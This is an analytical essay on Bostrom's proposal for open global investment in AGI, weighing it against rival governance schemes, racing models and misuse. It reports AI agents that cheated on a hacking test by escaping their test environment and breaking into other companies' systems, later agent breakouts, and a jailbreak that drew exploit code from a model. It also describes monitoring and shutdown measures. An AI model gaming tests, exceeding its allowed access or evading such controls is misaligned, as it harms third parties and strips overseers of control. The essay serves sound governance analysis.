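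A Manhattan Project for AGI has a similar gap. Barnett and Scher say a US national project would have to avoid, among other things, building a misaligned system and falling into the hands of people who want to seize power. They leave as an open research question what safety plan would let the project either build aligned AI or notice in time that its strategy was too dangerous. A government that owned the project could impose a plan more easily once it had one, but it would also be regulating itself, with the prestige of a secret national programme at stake.

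Some newer proposals do not share this gap. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from July 2026 that recommends a policy called Plan A, has the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier AI so that neither has to fear the other cutting corners. Delay is the plan's central feature, but AI Futures Project does not think people can prevent superintelligence for good, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, so the plan is a scheme for developing the technology rather than abolishing it.

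Bostrom's claim was reasonable for the models he had compared in 2025, before Plan A and MacAskill's treaty text existed, but it now needs narrowing. Every scheme that ends in AGI still carries a risk of rogue AI, and the plain CERN and Manhattan models address that risk as little as OGI does. However, some rivals contain provisions that OGI lacks. Proposals for a halt differ from OGI even more, and Bostrom can exclude them only by restricting the comparison to schemes for building AGI. That restriction makes the shared risks unsurprising, since any scheme for building AGI carries the risks of building it.

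### Two sets of ratings

Algon compares six arrangements on 17 features. Four of the rows bear on safety or on how soon a scheme could start:

| Feature | OGI-1 | OGI-N | Manhattan | CERN | Intelsat | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to enforce safety standards | Medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium-high | Low |
| Difficulty of securing intellectual property | Medium | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
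| Concentration of power | Low | Very low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Time to set up | Months | Months | Years | Years | Years | None |

The table has no row for rogue AI, misuse or the ability to pause. The nearest is the row on enforcing safety standards, where OGI does worse than all three public projects and better than the status quo. This is weak evidence against the claim that the models are all in the same position. Algon explains that the table follows Bostrom's opinion where he has given one and in many places uses the judgment of the AISafety.info authors, but the table does not mark which ratings are which. The entries on speed and on the difficulty of keeping a CERN-like project's secrets match arguments in Bostrom's paper. He does not rank the models by how well they could enforce safety standards, so those ratings appear to be the AISafety.info authors' own.

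Rating the status quo "low" and OGI-N "medium" is also odd, because Algon writes that versions of OGI with several companies are not hugely different from the status quo. Selling more shares to foreigners would not make a safety inspector more effective. The improvement must come from the government framework that OGI assumes, whose contents Bostrom leaves open. If that framework were weak, OGI-N would also deserve a "low".

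Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios against four core risks. In their *light-touch* scenario, which resembles the present, private companies develop AI with little government interference. In *threat of sabotage*, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to damage one another's projects.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
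| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

War here means a conflict between great powers over AI, and bad lock-in means that harmful conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent. These ratings are again the judgment of two researchers, who openly favour a halt and call the other three strategies reckless. The ratings are useful mainly because they separate dangers that Bostrom groups together in his reply.

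Barnett and Scher's ratings support him on loss of control. They think the risk is high under both a national project and lightly regulated companies, so moving AGI from private to public ownership would not remove the problem. But they disagree that both schemes share a gap on misuse. They rate the risk of misuse as low under a national project, because it could keep powerful models away from terrorists and hostile states, and high under light-touch development, partly because they expect companies to release very capable models openly.

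Part of that contrast comes from definitions. Barnett and Scher use "misuse" mainly for harm by rogue actors, and they count a government's seizure of power under lock-in, where the national project scores badly. If misuse includes harm that owners and governments order, the national project no longer looks safe, because it would protect the public from criminals with AI by concentrating AI in the hands of officials.

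OGI is not one of the four scenarios, but OGI-N with weak regulation would closely resemble light-touch development, and OGI-1 in partnership with the American government would have much in common with a national project. Bostrom addresses two of the four risks and leaves the other two, loss of control and misuse, to others. He hopes to make war less likely by letting rival countries invest, and to make dictatorship less likely by spreading ownership and keeping the company separate from the government.

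This division makes sense for an ownership scheme, since war and lock-in depend heavily on who holds power. Both are also serious dangers. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to develop superintelligence might be able to disarm every other military power without bloodshed and stop anyone else from following. The project could then decide whether to hand power back. If that is roughly right, critics should not treat the question of ownership as a distraction from the catastrophic risks.

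Proposals for a halt have the opposite gap. Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of their own favoured scenario. They largely leave to the future how humanity would develop AI after a halt, and they do not settle who would own the eventual AGI or how people would share its benefits. A critic who rejects OGI because it contains no plan for rogue AI should, by the same standard, reject a halt because it contains no plan for ownership. It seems better to treat each as part of a plan.

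### Whether a shared gap is an excuse

Suppose someone is choosing between three rental cars, and none of them has working brakes. The shared fault is an excellent reason to stay at home, if that is an option. Otherwise, it gives the driver no reason to prefer one car to another, and the driver might as well choose by price or comfort.

Bostrom replies that the other schemes are incomplete too. If governments are choosing between OGI, a Manhattan Project and a CERN for AGI, and all three lack rules on rogue AI, the omission does not count against OGI in particular. But this does not show that OGI is safe, or that anyone should go ahead with any of the three. Nor does it answer a commenter who wants AGI stopped, because comparing the schemes does not address whether to build AGI at all.

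Bostrom defends the narrower comparison by arguing that any governance design will fall short on something, and that the relevant alternatives are those with some prospect of being adopted, not a world in which everyone cooperates perfectly. He adds that people should remain open to better options as they become available. MacAskill also thinks the merits of an international project depend on the realistic alternatives, but he concludes that it is worth preparing good versions of proposals that look unlikely today. Some event might suddenly change political opinion, and leaders would then turn to whatever plan was ready.

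The case for a halt depends on how likely governments are to adopt one, and its supporters admit that governments are not ready. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist. It would be a mistake to compare a fully enforced treaty with OGI as companies and politicians would really carry it out. But even a low chance of adoption matters when the benefit could be very large.

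Whether OGI or a halt is the better cause depends on how much each would reduce the risk and how likely each campaign is to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the present course carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, which OGI would reduce to 17% and a halt to 2%. If a campaign for OGI has a 60% chance of success, its expected benefit is 0.6 × 3, or 1.8 percentage points. A campaign for a halt with a chance *p* of success has an expected benefit of 18*p* points. The halt is then the better cause if *p* is above 10%, assuming that the two campaigns require the same resources, that people can run only one of them, and that failure leaves the present course unchanged.

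Strong operating rules would change the result. If OGI with good rules on rogue AI and misuse cut the risk to 10%, a campaign with the same 60% chance of success would be worth 6 points, and a halt would need a one-in-three chance to match it. But the rules might also lower the campaign's chance of success. Much of OGI's appeal is that AI companies and their investors would accept it, and they may be less willing to accept rules that delay them by years. If their opposition halved the chance of success, the benefit would fall to 3 points, and a halt would need only about a 17% chance to match it.

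One commenter made this objection to Bostrom in general terms. The commenter agreed that the definition of OGI allows strict government rules, but pointed out that Bostrom also recommends the model because it needs no massive public funding and is agreeable to the industry. An expensive version that companies disliked would need a different defence. Bostrom replied that companies would probably still prefer government investment to being shut down, nationalised or outcompeted by a government project. That is plausible for public funding, which was half of the objection, but it does not show that companies would accept strict limits on what they may build.

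A fair comparison has to use the same version of OGI throughout. Bare OGI is easy to adopt, but it does little about rogue AI or misuse beyond what governments already do. OGI with strong safety rules might do a great deal, but it should then be compared with MacAskill's project or Plan A on how likely governments and companies are to accept those rules. Bostrom's general replies show that critics have no reason to prefer a bare Manhattan Project or CERN on these grounds, but not whether OGI is better than a rival that already includes some of the missing rules.

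## Rogue AI: whether company and government vetoes are enough

Bostrom's other reply on rogue AI was that the company and the host government can each refuse to go ahead with a dangerous system. But being able to stop a system does not oblige either of them to do so. An explicit provision would specify when someone must act and what they should do if the system is already out.

### What a provision on rogue AI would contain

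A provision would need at least four parts:

- A duty to detect and report: the developer monitors its AI systems, including those it never plans to release, and tells a named authority within a fixed time if one breaks out of its limits.
- Isolation: the developer trains and tests new systems where they cannot reach outside computers, and somebody other than the people who built the barriers checks that they work.
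- Authority to shut down: a named person can order a stop at any hour without first persuading the managers whose project depends on the system.
- A plan for a system that has already spread: governments and cloud companies agree in advance who will search for copies and who may switch off the computers running them.

Isolation is useful before a system escapes, and a shutdown order is useful while the system still runs on computers its developer controls. The plan for a system that has spread applies if both have failed.

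American politicians have focused on shutting systems down. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes a bill that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, and another that would leave control of the off switch with the companies. Experts doubt that an off switch is enough, partly because large models run in data centres around the world and a company may not control all of them. An escaped copy on a server rented under a false name would be even harder to stop, because someone would have to find it first.

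### The two vetoes

A veto point is a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a development or release. Bostrom counts two in OGI but only one in a Manhattan Project, where the government runs the project itself. He claims only that two vetoes create the potential for more checks and balances.

Suppose that any veto holder would wrongly let through 30% of dangerous systems (an invented figure). A state project with one veto would then let through 30%. In OGI, both the company and the government would have to make the mistake, which would happen 9% of the time if their errors were independent. But if the officials rely on tests that the company designed and ran, they will tend to miss the same dangers, and the figure could again be close to 30%. The second veto therefore adds little protection unless the government can investigate for itself.

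The risk also rises with the number of projects. If five companies each develop one dangerous system, and each system faces two independent vetoes, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%. That is higher than the chance for the single state project with its one veto. The argument therefore supports OGI-1 much better than OGI-N.

A state project can also have more than one veto. The US government owns the Tennessee Valley Authority, which needs licences from a separate federal commission to operate its nuclear power stations. MacAskill's international project would need the consent of six of its nine founding members to deploy a model. Private ownership makes it natural to separate the developer from the regulator, but a government that owns the developer can still separate them by law.

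The default when nobody makes a decision also matters. Under a licensing system, a company must wait for officials to approve its plans, whereas if officials only have the power to intervene, it can carry on until they do. Bostrom gives the host government the power to intervene and mentions licences only as a way to restrict AGI development to one company.

To use a veto, a company or government must know about the danger, have time to act and be willing to accept the resulting losses. Officials placed inside the company, as Bostrom suggests, would learn of dangers sooner and have more time. But they might also come to share the managers' assumptions and ambitions, which would make the two vetoes less independent.

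Willingness is a problem because a company that stops may lose to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a petition by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, who acknowledged that slowing down alone wasn't viable for any single developer. Governments have reasons to hesitate too. According to the same article, roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, so a government that blocked a leading company's next model might wipe out a good part of its voters' savings. OGI would give even more people, including politicians, a reason to dislike the veto.

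Company and government vetoes also don't help once a system has escaped, because they can block the next model but not a copy that is already running without permission.

### Whether shared ownership eases the race

Bostrom hopes that part-ownership would make rivals less eager to race. This is also an indirect argument about safety, since everyone could then be more careful. He cites a mathematical model from *Racing to the Precipice*, which he wrote with Armstrong and Shulman and which was published as a technical report in 2013 and a journal article in 2016.

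In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

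A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and that all teams start with the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. The teams have no reason to change their safety level when the gain equals the cost, which gives

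*s* = µ/(*en*),

or total safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, µ = 0.8 and enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.8/2, or 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.5, each team chooses 0.8 and the chance falls to 20%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that better relations could greatly reduce the risk even if the technology stayed the same.

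The effect of shareholdings on enmity is less clear. Suppose two countries care only about profit and each owns 20% of the other's AGI company, the limit Bostrom suggests. Each country gets 80% of the profit if its own company wins and 20% if the other does, so the rival's victory is worth a quarter as much as its own. Enmity falls from 1 to 0.75, and safety rises from 0.4 to about 0.53. To reduce enmity to 0.5, each country would need to own a third of the other's company. Governments also care about military power, which they cannot share the way they share profits, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

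Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of one another's capabilities can make a race more dangerous. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. With µ still at 0.8, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
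|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 60% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 49% |
| 5 | 1 | 84% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 68% | 73% |

This is a problem for OGI, because companies that list their shares must disclose more about themselves. Bostrom mentions as a drawback that listing could reveal sensitive information to competitors. If two secretive teams halved their enmity, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%, but if they also learned everything about each other, it would fall only to 49%. But AI companies already advertise their models' abilities, so the right-hand column may be closer to the present situation, in which case shared ownership would still help.

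Having fewer teams also improves safety in the table. When nobody knows any team's capability, going from five teams to two at full enmity helps more than halving the enmity among five. OGI-1 could reduce the number of American competitors and give the leader a larger lead, both of which raise safety in the model. But these changes come from the favours the government grants the company, not from worldwide shareholding, and a Manhattan Project could have the same effects.

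The model supports Bostrom's claim that less hostility would make a race safer, provided that shares do reduce hostility. But it covers only one route to disaster, in which the teams know exactly how much risk they are taking and accept it to win, and nothing goes wrong until one of them finishes the AI. A developer may instead lose control of an unfinished system without noticing.

### The incident of July 2026

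On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had left a closed test environment and broken into other companies' computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account. The company was testing its models' hacking skills and had deliberately reduced some safeguards. Most of the agents responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

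The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. They looked for the answers on outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. The agents continued even after most of them had found the answers they needed, because they believed the test also checked how they had got them, which OpenAI's version did not.

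| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using forbidden internet access and exchanging messages |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity crashes an internal service, and the security team starts work on it |
| 8 July | After repairs and the restart of testing, agents get back onto the internet |
| 9–13 July | Agents break into an application on the cloud platform Modal and into Hugging Face |
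| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, and for 11 days after 8 July the company had no useful control over them because it did not know what they were doing. But this was still far from an AI spreading across the internet. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), a machine-written summary, states that no agents left OpenAI's network. They attacked other companies from computers that OpenAI could switch off. If they had copied the model's weights to a server elsewhere, stopping the tests would not have been enough to stop them.

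Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. FOX 4 News' *OpenAI says AI model autonomously hacked rival's systems during internal test* (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. HCAMag's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing* reported that Hugging Face knew an autonomous system was responsible but not whose it was. One team at OpenAI had seen warning signs about six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not realise how serious the signs were.

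Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own servers, but only OpenAI could stop the model. OpenAI therefore had a working veto throughout, but it let testing resume because it misunderstood what had happened. A government veto would probably have failed for the same reason, since officials would have known even less. AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* notes that the incident would not have triggered a report under the advanced AI laws of California, Illinois or New York, although California's law does cover loss of control.

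A safety standard for releasing models would not have mattered either, because this model was not up for release. A duty to report the behaviour seen in May to senior staff and an outside authority might have mattered, and so might a ban on restarting tests after a breach until somebody had explained the breach and checked the repairs. A central place to report attacks by AI agents might also have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible.

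Meta had this problem too. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, an August article on the Office of Rep. Lieu's website, reports that a Meta model under development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's internet access. A rule on isolation would have to cover contractors as well as developers.

### Containment

OpenAI paused some of its training after the July incident and tightened its rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) admits that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run that used tools. Under the August rules, staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, a considerable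 expense for a company racing its competitors.

The new arrangements soon faced a real case on 20 September, when an agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. That was far quicker than in July. But the training run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff took about two and a half hours to end it by hand.

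In October OpenAI announced that it would stop giving its most advanced models internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The following month it described the whole approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. It therefore puts several barriers around each model, monitors everything the model produces, and automatically stops the work if the model reaches the internet.

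OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break through the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that their findings include new routes to the internet. It is much better for OpenAI to discover such gaps in a test, though nobody can be sure the models have found them all.

OpenAI has built a central emergency system that can stop any model running in its research facilities. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that output halts within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts if the control system itself fails. This is an improvement on two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the model. Such a system would have made little difference before 19 July, because until then nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop.

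The strictest isolation also ends before a model reaches the public. Once a model passes a safety review, OpenAI's employees can use it for ordinary work, and it may then have access to the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk and relies more heavily on alignment and monitoring from then on. An AI that behaved well only while it was isolated would be most dangerous at this point.

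OpenAI adopted these measures voluntarily and could relax them if a competitor got ahead. But it has asked for some binding rules. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it if the run uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. OpenAI has also urged governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control.

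Agafonow and Pérez (2026) go further and argue that governments must require isolated environments for AGI. They call these "cyber sandboxes" to distinguish them from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products in the real world under official supervision. They also want governments to restrict advanced chips to authorised laboratories. Their case rests on a study of OpenAI's governance, which was supposed to keep investors from interfering in its decisions but, they conclude, failed to produce self-restraint. If they are right, selling shares to investors in more countries is unlikely to produce self-restraint either.

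A host government could require AGI companies to isolate their models without changing who owns the companies. The events of July suggest that such a law would need to apply from the start of training, since the model responsible was never meant for release. It would also need independent inspectors to keep trying to break through the barriers, because OpenAI repaired its own in early July and the agents got through again almost immediately.

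## Misuse: by users, by owners and by governments

Isolating an AI during training offers little protection against misuse, because a company eventually gives people access to its models, and its own managers have access all along. The people who might misuse an AI are its users, the owners of the company that built it, and government officials. Ownership rules hardly affect what users can do, but they matter more for owners and governments because they help determine who can give the AI orders and who can object.

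### Users

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported the company's warning that the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not test it on their own defences first. Anthropic therefore gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

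The aim was to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It expected many other AI companies to have similarly capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

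No law obliged Anthropic to hold the model back. The company used its veto, as an OGI company could, but another company with the same model could have sold it to everyone. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards for a general release. On 9 June it found a way to sell the model more widely, releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public. American and British government testers had spent weeks trying to get past the safeguards, so the release was less abrupt than the dates suggest.

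Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers with fewer safeguards to a small group of vetted organisations. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange for signs of danger. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry go to a weaker model instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

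Some users will still find jailbreaks, which are ways past these checks. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviours. Anthropic doubts that any developer can prevent every jailbreak, and it tries to make universal ones very difficult to find.

### The export controls of June 2026

The host government used its own veto on 12 June, three days after the release, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

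Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter mentioned possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries. The government had learned of a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had discovered. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

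The episode was an encouraging test of how quickly the host government's veto could take effect. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was complying, even though it disagreed with the order and the legal basis was uncertain. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had never used this power before, and that export control experts doubted it applied, because customers use AI models remotely and the export rules do not cover remote access.

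The episode was less encouraging about the veto holders' judgement. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it, so both veto holders had let the model through before Amazon's report changed the government's mind. It is not clear that the government was right to reverse its position. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested could produce the same attack code, including some of its own weaker models and Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter.

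Outsiders could not easily check the government's reasoning. A Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) criticises the use of private, one-off letters, which leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary framework for vetting advanced models before release.

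The order also restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. An American criminal could have kept his access while an engineer protecting a British hospital lost hers. Such restrictions are awkward for OGI, which invites foreigners to invest in a company whose best products the host government may forbid them to use. Bostrom expects these restrictions and thinks fear of them may lead rival states to keep their own AGI projects. The June order had a similar effect among allies. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that some European lawmakers called the US power to restrict access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed to secure its own AI.

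The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. It had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

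A 99% success rate is less reassuring against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic reports that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, but in general a developer also has to notice repeated attempts and cut the user off. This is partly why Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days.

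Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a process set out in law. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. An explicit provision on misuse by users could use this scale to set the scores at which a developer must warn officials or withdraw a model. The government would need to check the scores itself, since the companies drafting the scale would lose money from a strict one.

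### Models from outside the scheme

All these measures work only if the model runs on computers that its developer controls or can cut off. Some developers publish their models' weights. They cannot recall the downloaded copies, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's classifiers, account checks or monitoring.

Moonshot tried a safeguard suited to this situation. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. In November it published the weights, as Raschka (2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

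A gap in the model's knowledge remains when someone copies the weights, whereas a classifier isn't copied with them. But an attacker with enough skill and computing power could try to fill the gap with further training. Moonshot had no obligation to the American government to do even this much.

An order like Lutnick's would achieve little against such a model. The United States could forbid American companies to host Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it could not remove copies from computers in other countries. Fully implementing OGI would not help much either. The rules for an American AGI company would bind only that company, and its shareholders, wherever they lived, would have no vote at Moonshot. If Moonshot became an OGI company too, its host government would be China's, which might have different views about publishing weights. Bostrom wrote in a comment that a Chinese version of OGI would by definition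 give foreign investors reasonably reliable property rights, but those rights would not restrict what the company published.

Only an agreement between governments could close this gap directly, and OGI leaves that to whatever countries find feasible. A CERN or Manhattan Project for AGI would have the same problem if models from outside the project remained available. In the meantime, flaws repaired through Project Glasswing stay repaired whichever model an attacker uses. This operating measure would work equally well under any form of ownership, but organisations have to install the repairs. Anthropic reports that checking and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

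### Owners

The safeguards in Fable 5 restrict the public, but the company that trains a model can run it without safeguards. The people in charge of an AGI company might therefore use the company's AGI to seize power without the help of soldiers and officials, which coups have usually required.

Besides the two vetoes and close scrutiny by the host government, Bostrom counts on an OGI company's place in civil society, which is more transparent than a secret state programme. He also expects wide shareholding to spread control.

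A commenter on Bostrom's paper doubted that shareholding would have this effect, because the people who build a superintelligence might influence it to benefit them over everyone else, including the other shareholders. Bostrom replied that insiders in any organisation may divert its resources to themselves, which scholars of corporate law call tunnelling. Government officials and the heads of charities do it too, so critics would need some reason to think companies were worse. He doubted that academic research would settle this, and thought the answer might depend on how far one trusts the particular people likely to run each kind of project.

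This is a fair reply to someone who wants a government project instead, but it does not show that wide ownership would prevent a seizure of power. Founders can use special share classes to keep control of a company after outsiders have bought most of it. Bostrom acknowledges that small groups hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta, although both are publicly traded. Even when all shares carry equal votes, shareholders act slowly. They usually elect directors once a year, and conspirators would be unlikely to disclose their plans to shareholders. Small shareholders also have little reason to spend time monitoring a company's managers. Bostrom notes that three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together control about 25% of the votes in the largest American companies. Much of the monitoring would probably fall to firms like these, which hold shares in thousands of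 other companies.

A stock market listing may do more to prevent a takeover than the votes do. Listed companies face disclosure requirements, outside scrutiny and rules on whistleblowers, which make a plot harder to hide. Bostrom counts these among the drawbacks that have kept some AI companies private, and suggests ways to reduce them, including waivers from the American regulator or a listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda. A company that took this route could have shareholders worldwide and still avoid much of the scrutiny that would make a takeover difficult.

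Operating rules could constrain owners more directly. For example, a law could require two or more people to approve any use of a model without its safeguards, and require the company to log such use in records its managers cannot delete. Independent auditors could test whether a model secretly favours the people who trained it.

### Governments

The host government might itself misuse AGI, for instance to watch all its citizens or to stay in power after losing an election. The company's veto is supposed to help prevent this, since officials need the company's cooperation to use its AI. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 tested this safeguard.

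The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which would stop the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations, according to Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. But in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

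Anthropic did not give way and survived, so its veto was real. But the appeals court's reasoning should worry anyone who relies on such vetoes. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work. The court thus accepted a company's ability to refuse a government's orders, which Bostrom's second veto requires, as grounds for calling the company a risk.

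How much a refusal achieves depends on how many AGI companies there are. With several (OGI-N), the government can look for a more willing supplier. With only one (OGI-1), a refusal could leave officials without the technology, but they would then have a much stronger reason to force the company to comply. They would also have more ways to do it, because they could threaten to withdraw the subsidies and special treatment to which the company owes its position.

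A government can also use its safety powers to pressure a company. According to Just Security, some people wondered whether the June export controls were aimed at Anthropic because of the earlier dispute. There is no public proof of this, and the Amazon report offers another explanation. But as long as officials can shut down a model without publishing a standard, a company may hesitate to refuse them anything, which makes its veto less independent.

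Two vetoes don't help if the company's leaders and the government want the same thing. Suppose a president and the head of AGI Corp agree to use its AI against the opposition. Each could stop the other, but neither wants to. The close partnership Bostrom recommends for keeping up with fast progress might make such a deal easier. A Manhattan Project would be at least as dangerous in this respect, since the government would not need a partner.

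Protection against this would have to come from people outside the arrangement, such as judges, legislators and foreign governments. Legislators could ban particular uses of AI by the state, whoever supplies it, which would be much more reliable than a clause in one company's contract. The Pentagon asked to use AI for "all lawful purposes", so a ban would narrow what that request covers.

### Whether foreign shareholders would help

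Foreign shareholders could make misuse easier if their shares gave them access to the technology. Ordinary shares in an AI company give an investor reports and perhaps dividends, but not the model's weights. A foreign government with a large stake might gain more, for example by getting a sympathetic director onto the board or learning where the company keeps its most sensitive work. Bostrom notes that American officials can already limit this by restricting foreign investors' votes and access to information.

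His protections for investors may create a greater risk of theft than the shares themselves do. If AGI Corp kept data centres and copies of its weights abroad, each additional site would give spies another target, and a foreign government that seized one might obtain a working model. A spy could remove the safeguards from a stolen copy, and export orders would no longer affect it.

Foreign shareholders have good reason to watch for a seizure of power by the company or its host government, because they would lose by it. The host government would also find them harder to intimidate than its own citizens. But ownership can also discourage criticism. A commenter on Bostrom's paper warned that investors in a leading AI company lose money if they speak against it or lobby for rules that reduce its value. A sovereign wealth fund with billions in AGI Corp might prefer not to publicise evidence of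 misuse.

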